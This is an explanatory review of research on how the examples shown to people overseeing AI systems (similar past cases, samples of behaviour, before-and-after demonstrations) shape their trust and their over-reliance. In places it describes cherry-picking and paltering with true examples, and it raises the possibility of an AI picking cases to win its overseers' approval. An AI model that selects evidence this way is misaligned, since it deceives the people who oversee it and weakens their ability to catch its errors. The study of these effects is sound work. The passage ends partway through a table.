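# Can an AI steer its overseers through the examples it chooses to show them?

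## What does it mean for an AI to choose the examples its overseers see?

A bank's AI system recommends that a loan officer refuse an application. Next to the recommendation, the screen shows three past borrowers whose incomes, debts and payment records were similar to the applicant's. All three defaulted, and the records are accurate. The officer must decide whether the recommendation is sound.

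People also use examples to check AI systems outside banking. Doctors compare a suggested diagnosis with earlier patients' scans, fraud analysts compare an alert with earlier transactions, and safety researchers read samples of a chatbot's conversations. They rely on examples because nobody can read everything a system has done, and because people find it easy to reason from cases. But a person or a system chooses those examples, and the choice can bias the reviewer's judgment even when every example is real.

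The loan officer is an overseer, meaning a person or AI system that judges whether another AI's output or decision is acceptable. An example is a single case shown to her to help her judge. Her three examples came from a pool, the full set of candidates, which here is the bank's records of past loans. A selection rule, fixed or discretionary, determines which cases from the pool she sees. If the rule is based on resemblance, it also needs a similarity measure, a formula that scores how alike two cases are.

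Researchers have proposed displays much like this one. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, which presents an IBM software toolkit, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) suggest that a loan officer can gain confidence in an approval by looking at similar applicants who were also approved. *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (2022) offers sample wording for a refusal: the applicant's late repayment resembles that of borrowers A and B, who had good conventional credit scores but "could not pay off". Both proposals show the officer similar people whose outcomes fit the recommendation, without having her look for similar people whose loans turned out the other way.

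### How a program finds a similar case

The usual method is a nearest-neighbour search. A program first writes each case as a list of numbers, which for a borrower might be income, debt as a percentage of income, and missed payments in the past year. It then treats each list as a point in space and computes the distance from the applicant to every borrower in the pool. A common formula is the weighted Euclidean distance,

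$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j (x_j - x'_j)^2},$$

where $x_j$ is the applicant's $j$-th number, $x'_j$ is the same number for the past borrower, and the weight $w_j$ sets how much that number counts. The program sorts the pool by distance and displays the closest few. The borrower at the top of the list is the nearest neighbour.

An invented pool of two borrowers is enough to show how much hangs on the details.

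| | Income | Debt (% of income) | Missed payments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €30,000 | 40 | 2 | unknown |
| Borrower A | €31,000 | 45 | 3 | defaulted |
| Borrower B | €36,000 | 40 | 2 | repaid |

With every weight at 1 and income in euros, A lies about 1,000 units from the applicant and B lies 6,000 away, almost entirely because of income, so the officer sees A, who defaulted. If the developer instead divides each figure by its range in the bank's records, say €50,000 for income, 100 points for debt and 5 for missed payments, A's distance is about 0.21 and B's is 0.12, so the officer sees B, who repaid. The second scaling is more sensible, but a developer could still make A the closer case by giving missed payments a low enough weight, and could plausibly defend that choice.

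Many systems compare something other than raw figures. A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers on the way to an answer, and some methods measure the distance between those lists, often using the last one before the answer. The reason, according to Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field, is that distances between raw inputs reveal something about the data but little about the model. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) give an example in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*. If a fraud model first tests whether a payment exceeds $10,000, two payments that differ only in amount can look nearly identical and still follow different branches of the model.

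A drawback of using internal lists is that the AI under review supplies the numbers that define similarity. An overseer may also misread the match. Poché and colleagues point out that someone looking at two red, round objects may assume the model matched them by colour when it was relying on shape.

### The kinds of example an overseer meets

Similar past cases are only one kind of example an AI can show. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, distinguishes the first three kinds below by whether an example shares the features of the case under review, its predicted result, or both.

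- Similar past cases have features close to those of the case under review, whatever their result.
- Prototypes are typical members of a class, such as a textbook diabetic patient, and may look quite unlike the case under review.
- Counterfactuals are near cases with a different result: the same applicant with a slightly higher income, now approved. Some methods take them from real records and others generate them.
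- Samples of the system's behaviour are transcripts or completed tasks that stand in for everything else it has done.
- Quoted passages are extracts from a longer document that support an answer.
- Rival outputs are alternative answers beside the one under review, for a person or an LLM judge (a large language model that grades other systems' work) to compare.
- Top-activating examples are the inputs on which a part of a neural network responds most strongly. Researchers use them to guess what that part represents.

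### Five places where a choice enters

Someone decides what the pool contains before anyone measures a distance. Weerts and colleagues, who tested their display with fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank, built the pool from cases whose true class was known, and they note that in money laundering the true class of many cases is never discovered. The gap is more systematic in lending, because a bank does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its pool of outcomes therefore holds only applicants whom some earlier policy accepted.

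The similarity measure used to pick examples can also affect how accurately people judge. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, asked online workers to tell butterflies from moths. Each question showed a test picture with the closest labelled butterfly and the closest labelled moth, but not the model's prediction. For one group, closeness was measured using an ordinary classifier's internal numbers. For another, it was measured using those of a network also trained on people's judgements of which pictures look alike. The distance formula and selection rule stayed the same. Accuracy was 60.5% in the first group and 95.3% in the second. Workers who saw randomly picked butterflies and moths scored 77.5%, so the ordinary classifier's neighbours were less helpful than random ones, even though that classifier labelled 97.5%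 of the pictures correctly by itself. When laypeople looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays, the same change raised accuracy from 63.8% to 79.1%.

Liu and colleagues see a problem with always using whichever measure looks right to people. If one model makes the prediction and a second model, built only to mimic human vision, finds the matching pictures, the pictures reveal little about how the first model made its prediction, and showing them becomes "persuasion rather than justification". Their own method trains a single network to do both.

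The rule must also determine which cases to show. Liu and colleagues distinguish three policies. A justifying policy shows the nearest case with the predicted label. A neutral policy shows the nearest case from every class. A persuasive policy shows the nearest case from the predicted class and the farthest from the other, so that the alternative looks absurd. On the X-rays, switching from neutral to persuasive raised accuracy from 79.1% to 90.0%, but the gain depends on the classifier rarely being wrong on these images. Liu and colleagues used the persuasive policy only to test their representations, and they warn that it probably leads to over-reliance, meaning that people accept an AI's answer when it is wrong. Another rule uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on a case would change if a given training case were missing. These tend to return outliers, according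 to *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021).

The number of examples is also a setting. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a credit application in which an algorithm picked six prototypes and the display showed only the top two. Domain experts thought two were too few to represent the data and preferred three or four. In the fraud display, the analyst sets the number, so the system's designer has at least one less choice to make.

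The order of the examples is the easiest choice to forget. A ranked list puts the closest match first, but a designer could instead start with the most alarming default. Liu and colleagues shuffled the supporting pictures within each question, so we can't learn the effect of order from their results.

An overseer who sees only the chosen examples can verify very little about how the AI chose them. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that, even in the simplest case, a person cannot easily check that an example really is the nearest neighbour without access to the pool it came from.

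### How true examples mislead

The loan officer's three defaulters may have come from a justifying policy. If so, the program searched only among borrowers who defaulted. In a large pool, it will find three fairly similar ones for almost any applicant, whether most such borrowers defaulted or hardly any did. The records are true, but together they give the officer almost no evidence of how often people like this applicant fail to repay. They mislead her only if she reads them as a fair sample of similar borrowers, which is the natural way to read them even if nothing on the screen says they are one. The fraud display of Weerts and colleagues instead retrieves the nearest past cases, whether or not they were fraud, so false alarms among them can count against the alert.

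Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately bad model that predicted every Black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. One version of its explanation showed the three most similar past candidates with their actual exam results. Those results were correct but hid the problem, because only a fraction of Black men had actually failed, while the model would have predicted failure for all of them. The display also correctly gave the model's accuracy as 93.7%, but didn't mention that predicting a pass for everybody would have scored 94.8%.

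Participants who saw the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those who saw less. This is direct evidence that accurate material can win approval for a bad system, though the study had only 83 participants. We also can't tell how much the similar candidates contributed, because the full display also added charts of each candidate's scores.

### Who does the choosing

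The same misleading screen can have three quite different histories.

In one, a fixed rule misleads people though nobody intended it to. The butterfly pictures that left people worse off than random ones are an example, since the rule was neutral and the researchers wanted to help. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, call unintended harms like this "pitfalls" and deliberate tricks "dark patterns". In their example, robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, and viewers with and without a background in AI thought it was intelligent, though the numbers gave them no reason to. They add that anyone who learns of a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern by using it deliberately.

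Alternatively, a developer may pick flattering cases. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists cherry-picking among the root causes of harm from AI explanations, and Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Under their definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if, among all the explanations the procedure could have produced for that case, it does not rank first by the criterion actually in force.

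It can be hard to check whether the stated rule is really in force. In the paper's worked example, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual that would win approval changes two things, her income (to €28,000) and her gender. Another changes three, giving her an income of €26,000, a permanent job, and one more year of age. If the criterion is the fewest changes, the first wins and exposes the model's reliance on gender. But the lender can look at both and then announce that it ranks by distance on rescaled figures, which is also a standard criterion. The second then wins, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044, and the lender appears to have followed its rule. In a run on real data, an auditor who checked ten such explanations would have found none that broke the stated rule, while a check of a hundred would have found eight.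 So a developer can choose flattering examples and appear to be honestly following a fixed rule, at least where it also gets to announce the rule.

The remaining possibility is that the AI itself chooses examples for their effect on the overseer. A language model would be doing this if it decided which past cases to cite in support of its own recommendation. A nearest-neighbour search doesn't count, even when it runs on the AI's internal numbers, because people wrote the selection rule and the AI only supplies the coordinates. There is little direct evidence of an AI choosing examples to win an overseer's approval, and the closest substitutes are analogies from persuasion research.

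Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had the language model GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. When the model was free to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When told to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.55 points, although an automated fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' theories false. Some of that 4.55-point increase may come from false claims, since the checker marked 5.9% of the constrained model's claims as false. The rest looks like paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade, and GPT-5.2, a later model in the same study, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

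*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to unprompted behaviour. It reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, made AI assistants more prone to paltering. The paper studies what assistants say in general, not which comparison cases they show an overseer, but the training rewards them for human approval.

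## Do similar past cases lead people to accept an AI's wrong answers?

The three defaulters shown to the loan officer do harm only if they change her decision. Researchers have tested whether similar cases change people's decisions in tasks involving birds, mushrooms, handwriting and salaries, and their results conflict. In some experiments, people who saw similar cases accepted more of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only its answer. In others, the cases helped. People tend to follow whichever answer the cases support, which explains much of the conflict.

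These experiments give direct evidence of how similar cases affect human judgement, but they are only an analogy for an AI that picks cases to win approval, because a fixed similarity rule or a researcher chose the cases in all of them.

### Measuring over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, points out that over-reliance can mean letting an AI make a decision it should not be making, as well as accepting wrong answers. The simplest measure is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. But this also counts people who would have made the same mistake without the AI, such as a loan officer who would have wrongly refused an applicant anyway.

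Many researchers therefore ask for an answer before they reveal the AI's, and then for a final one. Schemmer and colleagues turned this into two ratios. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases right at first, AI wrong, right at the end}}{\text{cases right at first, AI wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the AI could rescue the person:

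$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases wrong at first, AI right, right at the end}}{\text{cases wrong at first, AI right}}$$

Suppose the officer starts out right on 20 applications that the AI gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 15. Her self-reliance is 75%, and the five correct answers she gave up are over-reliance in the strict sense. Both ratios matter, because a display that merely makes people agree with the AI more often will raise AI reliance but lower self-reliance.

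Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) point out a drawback of the method in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People who have just committed to an answer may follow the AI less than they would at work.

### Birds that look like the AI's answer

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) had 355 online participants check an AI's identifications of birds from 200 species. For each photograph, participants saw the species the AI had named and its confidence, then said whether the AI was right. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. About 60 people used each display, and three of the displays matter most here. The first gave no explanation. The second added up to five nearest neighbours, all from the species the AI had named. The third showed neighbours that a program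 had re-ranked by comparing small patches of the pictures, with boxes marking the five patches it had matched in each.

| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.22% | 89.87% | 65.50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.22% | 96.28% | 64.75% |
| Patch-matched neighbours with boxes | 53.45% | 85.99% | 69.72% |

(The 96.28% follows from the other figures in its row, since half the answers were wrong.)

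People who saw the most similar past cases (nearest neighbours) accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Their overall accuracy was almost the same as with no explanation, but they accepted two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers.

The nearest neighbours may not be the only cause of that, because the groups judged different classifiers. People with no explanation checked an ordinary neural network, while people shown neighbours checked a system that names a bird by a vote among its 20 closest training pictures. Both are roughly 85% accurate on the full test set, but the voting system will tend to fail when a bird's look-alikes belong to another species, so its errors could be harder to spot even without the pictures. Everyone in the experiment, including the people with no explanation, first saw six representative pictures of the species the AI had named, so any harm from showing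 neighbours came from adding close matches to those typical pictures.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) avoided the mismatch in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Their 274 participants all saw the same 12 birds with the same AI suggestions, seven right and five wrong. Participants had a reference picture of each species and gave a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The suggestion then appeared in one of four forms: alone, with a heat map of the pixels that most influenced it, with the two nearest neighbours, or with neighbours that had their own heat maps.

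When the AI was wrong, people who had started out right kept their answer 88.8% of the time with no explanation, 83.7% with the heat map, 79.3% with neighbours and 72.7% with neighbours plus heat maps. The drop is statistically significant when the two groups that saw neighbours are combined, but the 95% interval is wide, from 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points. The 9.5-point drop for neighbours alone is only suggestive. The researchers also chose their comparisons after collecting the data.

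The neighbours also helped some people. Those who had started out wrong switched to a right suggestion 49.0% of the time with neighbours and 41.1% without any explanation. The gains and losses roughly cancelled, and final accuracy was 65.4% with neighbours and 66.9% without. So here too, similar pictures made people agree with the AI more often without improving their accuracy. For ten of the 12 birds, both neighbours belonged to the species the AI had suggested, so people rarely had an outright mismatch to notice.

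A second part of the experiment helps explain why. Participants had to guess the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, those who saw neighbours that matched its answer identified that answer 33.6 percentage points more often than those who saw heat maps. Working out the AI's answer from the neighbours didn't help them tell whether it was right.

### Examples that point away from the answer

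*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), comes closest to directly testing contrary examples. They used a bird test to divide 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts, then showed each person 12 birds, six of which the AI misidentified. With each AI answer, 67 participants also saw the three most similar training pictures, without species names. For half the birds, all three pictures showed the species the AI had named, and for the rest, at least two did not. For example, the AI called one Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three pictures showed Tennessee warblers.

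When the AI was wrong, experts kept a correct first answer 29% of the time if the pictures agreed with the AI's answer and 57% of the time if they clashed with it. The other participants read a written description of the bird's features instead, and whether the description fitted the AI's answer made no significant difference. Including words like "definitely" or "might be" in the explanation made no significant difference either. Because every participant saw some kind of explanation, there is no baseline to show whether agreeing pictures made experts more likely to give up a correct answer, clashing pictures made them less likely to, or both.

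People were also less likely to accept correct advice when the pictures disagreed with it. The difference was 26 percentage points among non-experts who had started out wrong and 16 points among experts, though the statistical evidence for experts was weaker.

The main evidence for the other side comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran a think-aloud study with 26 people, most of whom had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. Half the participants judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the rest guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant did 16 cases alone and then repeated them with an AI that was right on ten. For eight of the cases, the AI's answer came with two nearest neighbours. For the other eight, it came with a feature-based explanation, which shows how much each fact or word counted towards the answer.

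People shown neighbours were about 71% accurate on both tasks, compared with 60% to 61% for people alone and 62.5% for the AI alone. People shown feature-based explanations scored 60.6% on incomes and 64.4% on biographies. Chen and colleagues call these numbers exploratory. They also had no condition in which people saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the study can't show that neighbours reduce over-reliance compared with showing the answer alone, which is the comparison the bird studies make.

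Unlike the bird displays, theirs showed the true answer and the AI's own prediction beside each neighbour, so participants could see at once if the AI had misjudged two similar people. *Show me the evidence* divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Chen's neighbours offered both kinds of help, whereas unlabelled bird pictures offer only the first.

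Across the two tasks, participants made 78 decisions in which the AI was wrong and the screen showed similar past cases.

| AI's record on the two neighbours | Decisions | Correct despite the wrong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 20 |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 5 |
| Right on both | 33 | 9 |

When a wrong answer came with two similar past cases that the AI had judged correctly, people accepted it almost three times in four. The benefit of showing past cases came largely from the 23 decisions where both cases exposed an error. That warning was unusually reliable, since it never appeared in the 130 decisions where the AI was right. These counts are small and come from few people, and the groups of decisions may differ in difficulty. Still, they suggest that Chen's participants were about as easy to mislead as anyone else when the examples gave them no reason to object.

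In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2022), Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues had 501 people make mushroom-picking decisions with help from an AI, supported by heat maps, similar examples (nearest neighbours) or descriptions of concepts found inside the network. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most. Effects varied by item, and explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. Casolin and colleagues report that in this study examples helped people only in spotting incorrect advice, the reverse of what they found with birds. Because Humer's experiment is the largest of these, the bird results don't establish a general rule that neighbours increase over-reliance.

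One response is to always show the nearest case from every class, as Liu and colleagues did with their neutral policy. They warn that this shows people only a small region of the data around the case under review, and may give them a distorted idea of how the full data are distributed.

### How alike the cases look

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that plain neighbours did so badly because their resemblance to the photograph is itself persuasive. A nearest-neighbour search returns pictures that resemble the photograph as a whole, whether or not the AI's label is right. In one case, both systems mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the plain neighbours accepted the answer, and all three who saw the patch-matched ones rejected it.

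The patch-matched pictures were more varied by two standard measures of image similarity. They all came from the species the AI had named, so none was a labelled counterexample. Nguyen and colleagues think the variety made it easier to notice a feature that didn't fit. They also suspect that the boxes raised doubts when they were on the background.

One of their control groups helps separate these explanations. It saw the same kind of re-ranked pictures without the boxes, and its overall accuracy was 65.72%, hardly better than with no explanation. With the boxes, accuracy was 69.72%. So variety alone probably wasn't enough, and people needed to see which parts of the pictures the AI had matched.

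Neighbours can also sway people before they see the AI's answer. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 online workers whether each of 60 pictures had to do with baseball, and whether an image classifier would say it did. One group saw each picture alone. The other also saw the four nearest neighbours of each of the last 40 pictures. The classifier's answer appeared only afterwards, as feedback.

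The neighbours helped people predict the classifier's answers. In the last block they got 14.3 of 20 predictions right, compared with 12.8 without neighbours (though anyone who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14). But they also became worse at recognising baseball themselves. They labelled 98.9% of pictures correctly before the neighbours appeared, and 92.4% and 93.4% afterwards, while the group without neighbours stayed at about 98%. For one picture, 99% of people who saw it alone labelled it correctly, compared with 56% of those who saw it with its neighbours.

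The researchers deliberately chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, and those neighbours led people away from an answer that almost everyone gets right. Examples that conflict with a person's judgement can therefore mislead as well as correct. This isn't over-reliance in the strict sense, because participants saw no AI answer they could accept. Some may also have let their guess about the classifier influence their own label.

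Similar cases can also make an error seem less wrong to people who still recognise it. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes earlier experiments by Kenny and others in which people judged a network's readings of handwritten digits. Those who saw nearest neighbours still recognised the mistakes, but rated them "less incorrect" than people who saw none did.

### How much the viewer knows

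Ford and Keane's own experiment varied how familiar the material was. Their 96 English-speaking participants judged a network's readings of ordinary Arabic numerals and of numerals in Kannada, an Indian script they were unlikely to know. Each reading came with three nearest neighbours. Participants identified 77% of the errors in the familiar digits and 43% in the unfamiliar ones. They spent about the same time on both, roughly 15 seconds, and found the neighbours shown with misread Kannada digits fairly helpful, rating them 3.71 out of 5 on average.

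Every participant saw neighbours, so the study can't show that the neighbours caused the missed errors. It does show that neighbours don't make up for a lack of knowledge, and that people may find them helpful anyway. A viewer who doesn't know how much a Kannada "three" can vary can't tell whether a slight difference between two pictures matters.

Morrison's experts kept more of their correct answers than non-experts did. But whether the pictures matched the AI's answer affected how often experts kept their correct answers, while it made no significant difference for non-experts. This is partly because the non-experts who saw pictures identified only about 8% of the birds unaided, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Casolin and colleagues similarly found differences between kinds of explanation only among participants whose first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's, and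 even there the statistical evidence was weak.

So people who know more about a subject have a better chance of noticing that an example doesn't fit. But they would also get more answers right on their own, so they have more correct judgements to lose when every example fits. This second effect is the bigger concern for an experienced loan officer if someone has chosen the cases to agree with the AI.

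### How often the AI is right

The AI's accuracy doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Its error rates were similar, at 50% for both Nguyen and Morrison, 43% for Ford and Keane, 42% for Casolin and 37.5% for Chen. Casolin's participants did badly even though their AI was nearly as accurate as the one Chen's participants did well with.

How the AI compares with the person using it matters more. Morrison's non-experts were right about 8% of the time and their AI 50%, so deferring to it was sensible even though it meant accepting some errors. The confidence an AI displays matters too. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues in which people over-relied on a wrong but highly confident AI more when it gave examples than when it gave features or rules.

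High error rates in the laboratory also make a trade-off hard to see. Nguyen's classifiers are right about 85% of the time in ordinary use. Suppose people kept the same habits at that level of accuracy, which is a big assumption, and reviewed 1,000 answers, 150 of them wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 88 | 82.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 100 | 86.8% |
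| Patch-matched neighbours with boxes | 70 | 81.1% |

Showing nearest neighbours now gives the best overall accuracy but also lets the most errors through, because it encourages people to accept the AI's answers, and most of those answers are right. A company that chose its display by overall accuracy would therefore pick the one that leads people to miss the most mistakes. For an overseer whose job is to catch mistakes, the relevant measure is the number of wrong answers accepted.

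### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

The human experiments on similar cases date mainly from 2022 to 2024. Since then, researchers have turned to explanations written by language models and found similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on AI predictions when they came with a written explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People who saw only the predictions had been fairly good at telling right ones from wrong ones. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations built from features or rules often add nothing to the AI's prediction alone.

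*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a little more reassuring results. Written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), a difference well within chance. Neither study tested the effect of showing people similar past cases, but their results make it less likely that examples are uniquely dangerous, since fluent prose can also make people more likely to accept an AI's answers without helping them find the errors.

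The newest work on similar cases replaces the human participants with AI. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 language models an adapted version of Chen's income task. Chen's participants had been most accurate with neighbours, next best with no AI advice, and worst with feature-based explanations. All 14 models' results correlated positively with that order, and for eight of them the 95% interval for the correlation was entirely above zero. Four models reproduced the order exactly. Nine others had a correlation of 0.5, which with three conditions means that two adjacent conditions swapped places. On the biography task, the models did so well unaided that advice could improve their accuracy only slightly.

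This partly extends Chen's result to AI overseers, but only for accuracy. Kenny and colleagues compared the models' overall accuracy and did not separate out the cases where the advice was wrong. Seeing similar past cases could make a model more accurate overall, yet the model could still accept wrong advice when those cases gave no sign of the error, as Chen's human participants mostly did.

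## Does it matter which of a system's successes and failures people are shown?

The loan officer judges one recommendation at a time, but her manager has to decide whether the bank should use the system at all. Three similar borrowers aren't enough for that decision, because he needs to know how the system behaves in general. So someone shows him a sample of its work: a dozen applications it handled, a few it got wrong, perhaps a before-and-after comparison when the supplier updates it. He uses that sample to form a view of thousands of decisions he will never read.

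A person's trust in a system is well calibrated if it matches how good the system is. The simplest measure of calibration is the gap between the two. If someone thinks the system decides 90% of applications correctly when it decides 70% correctly, they are off by 20 points. But someone can be right about the average and still not know when to step in, so some researchers also test whether people trust a better system more than a worse one, or take over at the right moments. Seeing a particular sample of the system's successes and failures can improve people's results on one of these measures and worsen them on another.

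As in the experiments on similar cases, researchers chose what people saw, either directly or through fixed rules, so the evidence applies only by analogy to an AI that chooses which examples to show.

### Clear cases and doubtful ones

People who audit a model usually have time for only a few examples. In *Caution to the Exemplars*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters how clear-cut those examples are. They showed 320 people a model's explanations for either unambiguous cases, where human raters agreed on the correct label, or ambiguous ones, where raters disagreed. Unambiguous cases raised trust as long as the explanations were plausible, but lowered it when the explanations were highly implausible, because they helped people notice the problem. The effect also depended on whether people saw tables or pictures, so its strength may differ on other tasks.

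The effect probably works in both directions because, on a clear case, the viewer already knows the answer and roughly what the reasons should be. Suppose the system refuses an applicant with no income and five missed payments. The manager is reassured if the explanation points to the missed payments, and can see that something is wrong if it points to the day of the week the application arrived. With a borderline applicant, he doesn't know what the right decision is, so he can't tell whether a strange reason is wrong or just subtle.

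A supplier who wanted approval would therefore choose samples based on what it had to hide. It would show easy cases when the system's explanations look sensible, even if the system does badly on hard cases, and borderline cases when the explanations would look absurd on any other kind.

### Moments when the action matters

A self-driving car spends much of its time on stretches of road where almost anything it does is fine. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed skipping those and showing people "critical states", situations in which a few actions are much better than the rest. Their rule uses the robot's own estimates. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward the robot expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The situation is critical if

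$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $t$ is a threshold. In other words, the best action has to beat the average action by a wide margin. If braking for a pedestrian is worth 10 points, swerving −20 and driving on −50, the average is −20 and the margin is 30. On an empty road, where the three actions might be worth 10, 9 and 8, the margin is 1.

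The researchers trained two programs to steer through simulated highway traffic. Their crash rates were close, about once every 700 time steps for the better program and once every 640 for the worse one, but the worse one failed in a few simple situations that the better one had learned to handle. Of sixty people, twenty saw ten critical situations for each program, twenty saw randomly chosen situations, and twenty watched each program drive for a minute. All of them then said how likely they would be to take control in a series of traffic situations.

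People who had seen critical situations were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse driver than from the better one. The other two groups showed no significant difference. People who had seen critical situations also tended to trust the better driver more, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence for better calibration comes from what people said about when they would take control.

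The same people were also more willing than the other groups to leave either driver in control. So the sample that best helped people tell the drivers apart also seems to have increased their trust in the worse one.

Relying on the robot's own estimates has a further problem. A car that hasn't learned that red lights matter will compute a small margin at a red light, so the red light will never appear in the sample. Huang and colleagues treat such a gap as useful evidence, since a viewer who notices it can refuse to use the car, but viewers may not notice it.

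Their other experiment suggests that people react strongly to a failure they can see but hardly at all to the absence of a situation they should have been shown. In it, 72 participants in six groups judged a program that played the video game Pong. The researchers built the samples by hand so that each contained at most one kind of flaw. One group saw the program make a wrong move at a critical moment. They rated it significantly worse than the group shown a flawless sample on all three questions: whether they trusted it, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help. Another group saw a sample that left out an important situation. Their ratings were no lower than those for the flawless sample, though there was a faint sign ($p = 0.11$) that they would take control more often. With about a dozen people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

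### Before and after an update

People also have to judge whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, the system was an agent (a program that acts on its own) that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected its moves, and the software then swapped in whichever ready-made agent agreed best with the corrections. This happened five times. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse, and analysed the results of 280 people in four groups:

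- One group learned only that the agent had changed, and had to accept the new one.
- Another saw the old and new agents side by side on the board where they had just given corrections.
- A third saw the two agents on a random board.
- The last saw them on the board where their scores differed most.

An update made the agent worse if it lowered the agent's average score over 18 boards. People who saw the board they had corrected rejected these harmful updates only 42.0% of the time, while people who saw the board with the biggest difference rejected them 72.7% of the time. When the update had helped, it mattered little which of the two boards people saw.

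In the group that had to accept every update, the new agent beat the old one in 74% of comparisons on the familiar board, but in only 65% across all 18 boards. This gap suggests why the familiar board misleads people. An agent picked for agreeing with someone's corrections on one board will tend to look good there. The people who saw that board were the best at judging how the agents did on it, but they misjudged how the agents would do elsewhere, which is usually what an overseer wants to know.

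At the end, participants decided whether they or the agent would play a round for a cash bonus. Those who had seen the biggest differences chose the agent most often, though the increase was clear only against the random-board group ($p = 0.02$ on a one-sided test). Against the familiar board and no demonstration, the $p$-values were 0.068 and 0.078. Within the biggest-differences group, the people who chose the agent had higher-scoring agents than the people who didn't. In the other groups this wasn't so, which makes it better evidence of calibration.

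Participants did not give higher ratings to the display that served them best. Overall satisfaction was about the same for the familiar board (4.98) and the biggest difference (4.90). Participants rated the familiar board higher for helping them see how their feedback changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55). They were probably right, since the board they had corrected shows the effect of their corrections most directly. But a company that chose its display by that rating would pick the familiar board, with which people accepted about twice as many harmful updates.

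The winning rule also requires someone who can already score both agents on every board, because it selects the board with the largest difference. That person could simply report the averages instead. A developer who wanted approval could change the rule slightly to show the board where the new agent wins by the most. Both recordings would be genuine, and the display would look much like the one that helped people here.

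### Introductions that barely changed anyone's mind

A larger study gives little support to the idea that whoever picks the examples decides how much people trust the system, though those earlier results might suggest it. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and plan before collecting the data. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI that scores pictures of skin lesions for signs of melanoma.

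| Introduction | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive | Two very confident predictions |
| Negative | Two very unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can greatly change the AI's output |

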